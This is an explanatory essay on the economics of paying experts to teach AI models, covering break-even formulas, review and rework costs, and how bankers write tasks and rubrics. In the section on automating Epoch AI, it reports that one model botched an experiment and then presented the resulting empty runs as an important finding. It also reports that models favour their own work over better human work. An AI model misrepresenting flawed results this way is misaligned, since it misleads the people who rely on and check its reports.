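# Teaching an AI model a task once instead of having each person do it: the economics of expert-labelled data

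## Expert-labelled data and the case for teaching a model once

Expert-labelled data is material that people with professional knowledge make to train or test an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It consists of worked examples, judgements on the model's answers, grading standards and practice tasks. AI developers buy much of it from specialist suppliers such as Mercor, a San Francisco company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), Mercor places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In 2025 Mercor advertised for a poet at $150 an hour.

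In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Foody, Mercor's chief executive, why anyone would pay a poet so much. Foody answered that the poet teaches the model something once, and the model then applies it for billions of users. The poet's fee is a fixed cost, meaning it does not depend on how often people use the result. Suppose a developer buys a thousand hours of poets' time for $150,000 and the model then writes 100 million poems. The poets' pay comes to 0.15 cents per poem, leaving aside the supplier's margin, the engineering and the computing.

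Foody expects much office work to go the same way. An investment banker now reads a company's confidential documents and writes an analysis, then does it again a few weeks later for another client. In Foody's view, the banker will instead teach a model once to do the analysis. He expects customer support workers to stop answering tickets, look for the mistakes an AI system makes in answering them, and turn each mistake into an exercise the system can learn from. He compares this to software, which a company pays programmers to write once and then runs as often as it likes. He told Cowen he would not be surprised if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years.

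Foody gains if AI developers and other firms accept this argument, because his company sells the labour of the people who would do the teaching. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), he announced that investors had valued the company at $20 billion in November 2026. The work was still small in mid-2026. A former strategy consultant, in Pathless Path's *Will you train the models for pay?* (2026), cites Mercor's own count of about 2.5 million expert hours in the second quarter, or about 4,800 people working full time. He also doubts the prediction itself. The sample task he found in Mercor's consulting test, a revenue calculation from a chart and a customer breakdown, looked to him like work for a new recruit. By contrast, senior consultants spend their time coaching executives and sometimes taking the blame for a decision that went wrong.

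Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 despite a much lower opinion of the technology. His essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is about sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel thinks models are dreadful at this, and that each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts. He imagines a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to become a competent developer. Nobody would pay to educate such a person, who could then work on only one project at a time. But a model's training pays off across billions of sessions, so developers can afford to be "ludicrously inefficient".

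Patel's evidence for that last step is the AI companies' revenue growth. This growth shows that customers want what the models can do, but not that the revenue covers the cost of teaching them, or how much of it is due to expert data. His argument also applies only to common tasks. Some jobs regularly involve problems very different from anything in the training data, and Patel counts software engineering among them. He would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. Foody similarly says that models will struggle for a long time with the last quarter of what experts do, though he supplies experts and so has a business interest in that view.

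### What the experts supply

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it on general text. The model predicts the next word in a passage, then a training procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this over trillions of words. The resulting model has wide knowledge and can continue almost any piece of writing.

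A model trained on general text does not yet work like a professional, partly because much professional knowledge was never written down. Foody told Conversations with Tyler that in many areas of law, the right approach exists mainly in the heads of experts. A model can learn that approach only if it appears in the general text or somebody supplies it afterwards. Supplying it afterwards means adjusting the model's weights again, in one of two main ways. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score higher.

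The four kinds of material that experts contribute to this second stage include demonstrations, preference comparisons and rubrics. A demonstration is an example of a task done well, such as a finished poem or a contract clause, which the model learns to imitate. In a preference comparison, the expert picks the better of two answers produced by the model. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer to one task. For example, a rubric for a poem might add points for evoking a certain idea and deduct points for using a cliché.

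The fourth, a training environment, is a simulated workplace with files, software, tasks and automatic scoring, in which a model practises. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for the research group Epoch AI, describe several. In a copy of Excel, the model must build a table of revenue by region from raw sales data, and a grading program compares the result with a reference solution. In a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, which financiers use to look up market data, it must find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks. Each environment is a fixed cost. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, puts the price of a simulated website at about $20,000, paid once, and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

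Foody thinks a way to score answers is more valuable than a finished example. A demonstration gives the model one good answer to copy, whereas a rubric or an automatic grader can score thousands of attempts. Cowen objected that, for the philosopher Immanuel Kant, no rubric can capture taste, and poetry seems to be mostly taste. Foody replied that preference comparisons can cover what rubrics miss, since a person with taste can pick the better poem from each of many pairs without writing down why.

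### From crowd workers to professionals

People labelled data for AI systems long before poets did, and most of them needed no credentials. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* traces crowdsourced labelling to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who in 2007 led a team at Princeton that used it to increase the number of labelled images. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a dog, so it made sense to hire many people cheaply.

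The same thinking carried over to early chatbots. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic researchers collecting preference comparisons in 2022 chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and removed only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller set with heavier checking. This was reasonable for judging which of two replies seemed more helpful, but it is a poor way to decide whether a securities filing leaves out something the law requires, because people who do not know the answer will not find it by voting.

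By 2025, suppliers such as Scale AI, Toloka and Turing were replacing low-cost workers with specialists who write complex tasks meant to mirror the way a professional thinks, according to The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics, biology and engineering*. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reported that in September 2025 xAI, Musk's AI company, dismissed 500 people who had been training its Grok chatbot and told them it no longer needed most generalist tutors. It also announced that it would enlarge its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance. That growth may not have lasted, since Miller (2026), in *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, reports that the company had paused specialist hiring by June 2026.

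Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, describes professional gigs training LLMs gaining ground throughout 2026, some paying $100 an hour or more. The listings can be oddly narrow. Patel found suppliers seeking people to convert old documents into polished Word files, and lawyers to write realistic papers for company mergers. But Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* describes a growing global workforce that still sorts, labels and moderates text, images and video, in work that is often repetitive and badly paid.

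### Why one lesson can serve many users

A specialist's hour costs far more than a crowd worker's, so the buyer needs some way of getting more out of it. This is possible because data is non-rival, which means that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images, for example. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built a model of an economy around this property. Most goods don't have it. In their working-paper version, Jones and Tonetti (2019) give the examples of a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time, which are gone once one customer has used them.

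The simplest form of their model has a firm producing output *Y* from labour *L* and data *D*:

*Y* = *D*^η × *L*

The exponent η (eta) measures how much data matters. If the firm doubles its labour but keeps the same data, output doubles, because the extra workers can all use the existing data. If it doubles both, output more than doubles. With an illustrative η of 0.1, output rises by a factor of about 2.14. Economists call this increasing returns, and it favours large scale.

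Data and trained models are both non-rival. Several firms can train on the same data, and a single trained algorithm can run in one car or in a million. Human skill is more limited. Jones and Tonetti point out in a VoxEU column that hospitals cannot all employ the world's best radiologist at the same time, but they could all use the best data. Similarly, a lawyer who has learned to review leases can do it for perhaps forty hours a week, so more leases need more lawyers, each of whom has to learn the work from the beginning. The owner of a model that can review leases copies the weights onto more machines. MIT News quotes Danielle Li, a professor at MIT, telling *The New York Times* that "A.I. allows the skill to live outside of people". She meant it as bad news for experienced workers, whose pay depends on their skill being rare.

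The theory fits expert data imperfectly. Jones and Tonetti had in mind data generated as a by-product, such as the record of each mile a car drives, while somebody has to commission a poet's rubric and pay for it in advance. They also draw conclusions about who should own data, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity has replied that those conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The case for teaching a model once depends only on the fact that copying a set of weights leaves the original intact. Running each copy still takes processors and electricity, which are rival, so every use costs money.

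A task is often taught more than once, because competing developers pay separately to teach it to their own models, each wanting an advantage over the others. Two founders of companies that build training environments told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much as a licence the seller can offer to several laboratories. Such a premium is expected for a non-rival good, because a seller who grants exclusive rights gives up all other sales.

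Foody has since narrowed the claim. In his November 2026 announcement, he wrote that professional work depends on knowing both how a task is done and how a particular company does it, with its own systems, policies and standards, and that an AI system lacking either will fail in practice. Teaching a model to draft contracts may benefit every law firm in the world, but the cost of teaching it how one firm drafts them can be spread only over that firm's contracts. Foody's view calls for some caution because it gives Mercor more teaching to sell, but anyone who has had to learn a new employer's way of working will find it plausible.

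### Doing a task and learning a task

Foody and Patel make different comparisons, which are often confused in discussions of the subject. Foody compares teaching a model with having many people *do* a task. The banker in his example already knows how to analyse a company and is tired of repeating the work. Patel uses an imaginary programmer to compare teaching a model with having people *learn* the task.

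Whether a model seems worth teaching can depend on whether the expert time is compared with the hours people spend learning the task or the hours they spend doing it. Suppose a hospital group introduces a new insurance form. Two hundred clerks each need five hours to learn it, or 1,000 hours in all. Each clerk then completes twenty forms a week at ten minutes apiece, which adds up to about 33,000 hours over a fifty-week year. If teaching a model to fill in the form took 5,000 hours of expert time, the project would look wasteful compared with the 1,000 hours of learning but worthwhile compared with the 33,000 hours of form-filling, before counting the cost of computing and of having somebody check the results.

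For an employer, the hours spent doing a task usually matter more than the hours spent learning it, because the work recurs and appears in the wage bill. Part of a professional's wage already repays years of education, so an employer who counted both the full wage and the cost of the degree as savings would count some of the money twice. A society deciding how many radiologists to train might avoid some of the cost of training, but only for people who have not yet trained, since the money for educating practising radiologists is already spent. If hospitals want a radiologist to check the model's reports, some people will still have to learn to read scans.

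## When teaching a model once is cheaper: the break-even calculation

An employer who needs a task done *N* times can pay people *c* each time, for a total of *cN*. With a model, somebody first pays a one-time teaching cost *F*, made up of expert pay, the supplier's margin, engineering and computing. Each use then costs *v*, which covers computing, human checking and the expected cost of errors, so the total is *F* + *vN*. Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even volume *B*, the number of uses at which teaching the model has cost the same as having people do the work:

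*B* = *F* / (*c* − *v*)

Every task beyond *B* saves *c* − *v*. If *v* is as large as *c*, teaching the model never pays for itself, however little it costs.

This version fits Foody's comparison, in which people already know the task. If *M* people would each have to learn it first, at a cost of *L* per person, the human total rises by *ML* and the break-even volume falls:

*B* = (*F* − *ML*) / (*c* − *v*)

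Where *ML* is larger than *F*, the model is cheaper from the first task, as long as *v* is below *c*.

The hospital group's insurance form, for example, takes a clerk ten minutes to fill in, and teaching a model to do it would take 5,000 expert hours. If a person can check a completed form in two minutes and computing costs almost nothing, each form saves eight minutes. The time saved then equals the time spent teaching after 37,500 forms, or a little over nine weeks at 4,000 forms a week. Subtracting the 1,000 hours that the two hundred clerks would have spent learning the task lowers the break-even point to 30,000 forms.

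Some clerks will still have to learn the form in order to check the model's work. If fifty do, the saving is 750 hours and break-even comes at about 31,900 forms. These figures assume that an expert's hour costs the same as a clerk's. If it costs three times as much, break-even rises to about 107,000 forms, or six months of work. Saving people the time to learn a task makes little difference here, where each clerk repeats the task a thousand times a year, but it matters more when training is long and each person does the task rarely.

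### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A developer hires 200 experts through a supplier, a number consistent with Patel's estimate for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Each expert works 50 hours at $100 an hour, for a total of $1.0 million. The supplier keeps 35% of what the developer pays, so the bill is $1.54 million. Engineering and computing add $1.5 million, bringing *F* to about $3.04 million.

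A person takes two hours to do the task at $60 an hour, so *c* is $120. The model costs $2 per task to run. Somebody on the same wage spends fifteen minutes checking each result, which costs $15. One result in twenty is unusable and a person redoes the task from scratch, which adds an average of $6. The per-use cost *v* is therefore $23, the saving is $97 per task, and break-even comes at about 31,300 tasks.

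If customers need the task 500,000 times a year, the developer recovers the $3.04 million cost of teaching the model in 23 days. An employer who needs it 400 times a year would save $38,800 a year and take 78 years to recover the same cost, ignoring interest. That saving is a return of about 1.3%, which would not cover the interest on a loan, so the employer would never break even. The training also goes out of date. If it lasts three years, the model must do the task more than 10,000 times a year to break even.

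The $2 running cost may be too low for difficult work. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis of Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models. It averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on a collection of benchmarks. Those tasks are not routine office work, and cheaper models can handle many jobs, but the figure is a useful high estimate. The table shows how it changes the example, along with the effects of changes in expert pay and checking costs.

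| Change to the example | Per-use cost | Saving per task | Break-even volume | Time at 500,000 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $23.00 | $97.00 | 31,300 | 23 days |
| Experts earn $200 an hour | $23.00 | $97.00 | 47,200 | 34 days |
| Running the model costs $26.54 | $47.54 | $72.46 | 41,900 | 31 days |
| Checking costs $75 | $83.00 | $37.00 | 82,100 | 60 days |
| Running costs $26.54 and checking $75 | $107.54 | $12.46 | 243,900 | 178 days |

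Doubling the experts' pay raises the break-even volume by half. Raising the cost of checking from $15 to $75 multiplies it by 2.6. The higher figure is plausible, since $75 pays for an hour and a quarter of the original worker's time or about twenty minutes of a $200-an-hour lawyer's. The last row is much worse than either of the two above it because the saving per task is the difference between two large numbers, and when *v* is close to *c*, a change of a few dollars has a large effect on the break-even volume.

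The experts' fees are a small part of what a popular task costs, though they get most of the attention. In the original example, the first year's 500,000 tasks cost $14.5 million with the model and $60 million without it. Customers spend $7.5 million of that $14.5 million on checking the model's work, more than twice the cost of the teaching, and they pay for checking again every year.

Computing will probably become a smaller part of the bill. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. The cost of human checking depends on wages, and no comparable fall in those is in sight. However, users tend to spend some of the saving on stronger models, and the strongest are not worth their price for every task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating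 Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks already cannot justify paying for Fable 5.2. They work at SemiAnalysis and were promoting its benchmark of high-value work, so they had a reason to stress the gap between expensive tasks and ordinary ones. Even so, a $26.54 run is not worth paying for when a person can finish the task for $20.

A real budget includes more costs than this one. *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) divides the cost of a dataset into labelling, curation (including collection and cleaning), computing, delay and risk. Delay is easy to overlook, but at 500,000 tasks a year, each month without the model costs customers about $4.0 million in lost savings, more than the whole cost of teaching it. A developer can therefore have good reason to pay experts well above the going rate to finish sooner.

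The example also combines the developer's teaching costs with its customers' savings. If the developer charges $12 per task, it earns $10 after running costs and needs about 304,000 tasks to recover its $3.04 million, while customers save $87 on every task from the start. If competition pushes the price down to $4, the developer needs about 1.5 million tasks. Teaching a model can therefore save money for the economy as a whole even if the developer loses money on it.

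### Small users and shared lessons

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues at MIT applied this kind of comparison to real occupations, focusing on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. One example is a small bakery considering a camera system to spot spoiled ingredients. Bakers spend about 6% of their time checking food quality, so automating that work for five bakers on $48,000 each would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to develop and maintain. They estimated that, at the costs of the time, firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for only 23% of the wages paid for work that computer vision could do.

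The bakery is too small to justify teaching a system for itself alone. But a thousand such bakeries spend $14 million a year on checking ingredients, so a supplier who taught one system for all of them might profit. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which Thompson also worked on, examines what happens when users share a system in this way. It also drops the assumption that a firm must automate a task completely or not at all.

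Their model begins with the wage bill *H* for doing a task entirely by hand, which is the wage multiplied by the time per decision and the number of decisions. If a firm adopts AI, its total cost in simplified notation is:

(1 − *δr*) × *H* + *K*

Here *δ* (delta) is the share of the work that AI could in principle take over, *r* is the share of that work it actually takes over, and *K* is the cost of the AI system. For instance, a truck driver inspecting a vehicle checks fluid levels by eye and listens to the engine, but a camera can help only with the visual checks. If visual checks make up 60% of the inspection and the system takes over three-quarters of them, the firm saves 45% of the wage bill and pays *K*.

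The cost of the system has four parts:

*K* = *E* + *dD* + *tST* + *gG*

*E* is the cost of the engineers who build and maintain the system. The second term, *dD*, is the cost of *D* labelled examples at a price of *d* each. The third, *tST*, is the cost of training, where *S* is the size of the model, *T* is the number of training steps and *t* is the price of training computation. The last, *gG*, is the cost of running the finished model for *G* processor-hours at a price of *g* each. *G* grows with the size of the model and the number of decisions, so a bigger model costs more both to train and to use. In the break-even formula, *E* + *dD* + *tST* corresponds to *F*, and *gG* is part of the per-use cost, together with the wages of whoever does the rest of the task.

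The calculation has no separate term for renewing the data. Li and colleagues count monitoring, new data and retraining as maintenance, which they include in the cost of engineering, data and training. If a firm replaces a share *ρ* (rho) of the examples each year, its data bill for the initial teaching and the following *n* years is *dD*(1 + *ρn*). In the worked example, replacing half the expert data each year for three years would add $2.3 million and raise the break-even volume from 31,300 to about 55,100.

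### Why it may pay to stop short of full automation

How much work the system takes over depends on its accuracy, which gets harder to improve as it rises. Li and colleagues trained image-recognition models under 80 combinations of task difficulty, amount of data and model size, and fitted a curve to 4,000 observations. Errors fell with more data, more training and larger models, but each increase helped less than the one before. Raising accuracy from good to nearly perfect can therefore cost far more than making it good in the first place.

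To turn accuracy into saved labour, they use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that one can think of as the number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle an answer. If a scan could show any of eight equally likely conditions, it takes three questions to settle which one. Human specialists also make mistakes, so suppose their usual standard leaves an uncertainty of 0.2 questions. A model that leaves 0.9 has removed 2.1 of the 2.8 questions that a specialist would have had to resolve, and *r* is 2.1/2.8, or 75%. In general:

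*r* = (initial uncertainty − uncertainty left by the model) / (initial uncertainty − uncertainty that the job allows)

A firm then keeps improving the model until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, which requires a second break-even calculation. If a further $10 million of expert data lowered the per-use cost in the worked example from $23 to $10, it would save $13 a task and pay for itself after about 770,000 tasks, or a year and a half at the higher volume. A developer with a third of that volume would need more than four and a half years to recover the money, and might reasonably leave the remaining checking and corrections to people.

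Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using job descriptions and wages from US government data. They asked 3,778 people familiar with the occupations how often workers normally make mistakes, and used the answers to set the accuracy an AI system would have to reach. They found that automation by firms acting alone was worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, with most of the saving coming from partial automation. When one supplier could spread the cost of a system across every firm in the economy, this share rose sharply, and it became worth building better systems that left people with less to do.

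That last result is the closest thing in the economic literature to Foody's argument, and the researchers behind it don't sell expert data. It needs some discounting, though. Li and colleagues took their prices for data and computing from the 2024 study and ran their survey in late 2023, so both predate a large fall in the cost of AI. They held wages fixed and didn't count any benefit from AI doing a task better than a person. They expect the same reasoning to apply to language models, because these have similar diminishing returns, but they tested it only on images.

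A more serious problem is the assumption that human time shrinks in proportion to uncertainty. It rests largely on psychology experiments, some of which measured how quickly people choose between options or read a word. The assumption may hold when a radiologist has to choose between two findings that a model has picked out of eight. But a lawyer who receives a forty-page contract with one bad clause still has to read all forty pages, so a model may save very little work even when it removes most of the uncertainty.

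### The cost of checking and redoing

OpenAI's *GDPval* paper (2025) introduced a benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, in which professionals compare a model's work with that of an experienced human. The paper also calculated how much time and money OpenAI's models could save. Counting only the model's own time and fees, GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than the experts and 474 times cheaper. These ratios exclude the time and cost of having a person review the result.

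The paper therefore also gives a calculation in which an expert reviews the model's work and does the task personally if the work is not good enough:

expected cost = running cost + review cost + (1 − *w*) × human cost

Experts took about seven hours on average to do a task, at a cost of $361, and nearly two hours to review one, at a cost of $86. The share of tasks on which the model's work is at least as good as the expert's, *w*, is about 39% for GPT-5. If the expert reviews the model's work and does the task themselves when it falls short, the expected cost is roughly $307. That makes using the model about 1.2 times cheaper than having the expert do every task, down from 474 times cheaper before counting review and rework. If the expert instead keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is acceptable, the advantage grows to about 1.6 times. However, this assumes that every attempt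 has the same chance of success, and a model that misunderstands a task may well misunderstand it again.

Models have since improved a great deal. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark appeared. OpenAI put the model's rate of wins and ties at about 71%. With the review cost unchanged, that rate lowers the expected cost to around $192, a little over half the human cost. Even if a model never failed, the $86 review would remain, so the work cannot become much more than four times cheaper as long as an expert reviews everything. Any further saving would require quicker or fewer reviews.

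OpenAI's calculation fits directly into the break-even formula. If *m* is the cost of running the model and *k* the cost of checking, then *v* = *m* + *k* + (1 − *w*)*c*, and the break-even volume becomes:

*B* = *F* / (*wc* − *m* − *k*)

The model can pay for itself only if *w* is greater than (*m* + *k*)/*c*. In the worked example this is 17/120, or about 14%, which is a low threshold. If checking costs $75, the threshold rises to 64%. The example's $6 rework cost is a strong assumption, because it requires a person to accept 95% of the model's results.

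For some kinds of work the rate is far lower. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and an agent's score is the share of its results that are at least as good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% when set to high effort.

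Putting those rates into the worked example shows how quickly the economics can change. At 2.5%, each use of the model costs more than hiring a person, so it never breaks even at any volume. At 15.8%, the model saves $1.96 a task and needs 1.55 million tasks to break even. At 41.3%, it saves $32.56 a task, and break-even falls to about 93,300 tasks, or 68 days at 500,000 a year. These figures are not predictions for any actual task, because freelance projects are often much larger than two hours' work and running Fable 5.2 costs more than $2. The index's co-developer, Scale, is also in the expert-data business, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

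The formula assumes that the checker redoes every failed task completely, which overstates the cost of using the model when correcting a few errors would be enough. It also assumes that the checker notices every failure, which understates the cost when some are missed. Both assumptions are easier to judge from cases in which someone tried to use the results.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that he had already written himself. He gave the model the data and the idea for the piece, then sent it about forty comments over two rounds. The comments fixed some problems, such as missing graphs, but so many small errors remained that Ho thought he would be better off rewriting the article from scratch. The time he spent checking would then have been added to the full time needed to write it himself. He also tried to have an AI agent copy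 an article to a publishing site, a job that takes him about two hours. The agent's cursor at one point hovered over the button that would have sent made-up footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho avoided this embarrassing mistake because he was watching, but watching used up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

Epoch AI extended the exercise in October 2026 by having six models attempt 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get and made one attempt without help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

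The work saved is less than 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if an employee had submitted it, and that a person still has to find and fix each mistake. Some mistakes are hard to find. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A checker would need to understand how such an experiment works to notice the error.

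Scores rose in the next round, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that all six models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees on every task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. The models also tended to prefer their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone hoping to cut the cost of checking by having a model check its own work.

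Epoch AI does not sell expert data, and it graded the results as an employer would. But it is one small research organisation with exacting standards, and Ho chose tasks he expected to be difficult. Models can suddenly become good enough to do simpler work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Charts are also quick to check because most errors in them are visible to the reader.

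Where checking is slow, an employer can still save money by doing less of it. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that the best arrangement is to let the model decide the cases it is highly confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. If only one task in five needs a $75 check, checking costs an average of $15 per task, and the worked example again breaks even at 31,300 tasks. Agarwal and colleagues also found that, under this arrangement, showing people the model's answer adds little, because people make less effort when the model appears confident. The arrangement depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. It would not have caught GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment, in which the empty runs appeared as a main result rather than a reason for doubt.

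## How an expert's hour becomes a skill in the model

The teaching cost *F* covers a series of jobs, from choosing the task to testing the trained model. A spreadsheet for a leveraged buyout, in which an investor buys a company largely with borrowed money, shows what each job involves. Suppose the investor buys a company for $100 million, using $40 million of their own money and a $60 million loan. The company's profits repay $20 million of the loan over five years, and the investor then sells the company for $130 million. After repaying the rest of the loan, the investor has $90 million, a return of about 17.6% a year on the original $40 million.

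The banker's spreadsheet forecasts the profits, tracks the loan and shows how the return changes with the price, the interest rate and the value at sale. *MBABench* (2026), a test of AI systems on financial spreadsheets, describes a linked income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement as the foundation of most such work. Because the statements use one another's figures, a single wrong formula can cause errors throughout the file.

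### Hiring the bankers

OpenAI has paid for spreadsheets of this kind. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were helping to train its models under Project Mercury. The bankers came from firms such as JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and KKR, and earned $150 an hour (El Chmouri, 2025, *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload*). They wrote prompts, or instructions for a model, and built Excel spreadsheets for transactions such as restructurings and stock market listings.

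Each contractor was expected to submit one spreadsheet a week. A reviewer commented on it, and the contractor fixed any problems before it went into OpenAI's systems. The spreadsheets had to follow the industry's formatting conventions, including margin widths and italics for percentages. At that pace, 100 contractors would produce about 5,000 spreadsheets in a fifty-week year. Assuming each spreadsheet took ten hours, the bankers' pay would come to $1,500 per spreadsheet, or $7.5 million a year in total.

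Applicants first spent about twenty minutes answering a chatbot's questions about their CV, then took a test on financial statements and another on building a spreadsheet. Mercor also looks for skill in writing prompts and rubrics, since a banker can be very good at buyouts and still struggle to write down what makes a buyout spreadsheet good. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), a set of professional tasks for testing models, it interviewed experts and then paid the promising ones to take a one-to-two-hour test of this skill.

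OpenAI told Bloomberg that it uses experts to improve and evaluate its models, and that outside suppliers recruit, manage and pay these experts. The later steps are easier to follow in a project by one such supplier, Handshake AI. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes how 172 current and former bankers made 100 tasks, some of them involving buyouts. Handshake sells this kind of work, so it gains if AI developers believe that good data needs a lot of expert time.

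### Choosing and writing the task

Handshake began by running two surveys, with 322 responses in total, and interviewing eight experienced bankers to find out what junior bankers do. It used the answers to decide how many tasks of each kind to commission. Financial modelling made up 37% of the final set, valuation 30% and material for clients 27%.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar survey by Mercor of 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their time on core professional work. The rest was meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. A model that could do every core task would therefore leave more than half of the working week unchanged, unless it also reduced the need for meetings and messages.

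Someone writing a Handshake task starts from a job they once did at a bank and words the request much as a senior banker would have. The request states the goal and the constraints but leaves some decisions open, such as which assumptions to use. The writer also supplies any files the job requires, without confidential information from the original deal. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) also based its tasks on real work, using professionals who averaged 14 years of experience. Handshake's bankers averaged 3.4 years, which suits a project about junior work because they had done that work recently.

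Mercor goes further to make the files realistic. Its experts took roles such as partner, analyst and customer, and spent five to ten days carrying out an invented project. They emailed one another, did research and produced the documents a client would receive. Each project left an average of 166 files, which the experts used to write 14 or 15 tasks. The role-play is expensive, but its cost is spread over all the tasks that use those files.

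### Turning an answer into a rubric

The expert who wrote the task then does it. Handshake's tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21. They also explain the steps and the main judgement calls, since a finished spreadsheet doesn't show why the banker chose one growth rate over another. The result is the reference answer, which can also serve as a demonstration.

Next, the author compares the reference answer with an AI model's attempt at the same task and writes a rubric to distinguish good work from bad. Each of Handshake's criteria is worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points, depending on its importance, and a task has 150 criteria on average. They check, for example, whether the method is right and whether a figure is consistent across files.

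Some criteria would not occur to an outsider. In a buyout, the interest a company pays depends on its debt, which depends on how much cash it has left after paying interest. The spreadsheet's formulas therefore form a loop, and bankers include a switch to turn the loop off when it causes errors. The buyout rubric in *FrontierFinance* (2026), another set of financial tasks, gives no credit for this criterion if the switch is missing or if the spreadsheet avoids the loop with a typed-in interest figure. It also gives 20 points if a reader can trace most of the calculations, and only 5 if the structure is hard to follow.

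A grader, usually another AI model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then:

score = points for the criteria met / total points available

Suppose a very short rubric gives 5 points for the correct return, 3 for formulas that update when the purchase price changes, and 2 for standard formatting. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 8/10, or 0.8.

Suppliers disagree about how long a rubric should be. Mercor's tasks average about four criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Handshake's much longer rubrics give credit for partial success. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that partial credit can be more useful for training, because it rewards a model for getting closer to a complete answer.

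### Checking the task

At least four bankers worked on each Handshake task. A second banker reviewed the request, the files, the reference answer and the rubric, and sent them back until both were satisfied. Two more bankers then had to accept the result, and either could return it for further work.

Mercor used a more direct test on 96 of its 480 tasks, having experts who had neither written nor reviewed them do the work from scratch. One task in ten had a minor fault in its prompt, rubric or labelling. Experts had also overestimated how long these tasks take, putting them at 1.70 hours on average when the new experts needed 1.37. In the break-even formula, an estimate that high would raise the human cost *c* by about a quarter and make the model look like a better investment than it is.

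All this checking takes far more time than the task itself. Handshake's bankers worked more than 5,700 hours to produce 100 finished tasks, or about 57 hours each, including grading and abandoned drafts. Doing a task once accounts for about five of those hours. At Project Mercury's rate of $150 an hour, 57 hours would cost $8,550.

A sound task can still be useless for training if it is too easy or too hard. Lab researchers and founders told Barber and Denain that they want a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the developer needs another expert to solve it without help before trusting the task. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A spreadsheet task can therefore go from too hard to too easy between one year's model and the next.

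### The environment and its price

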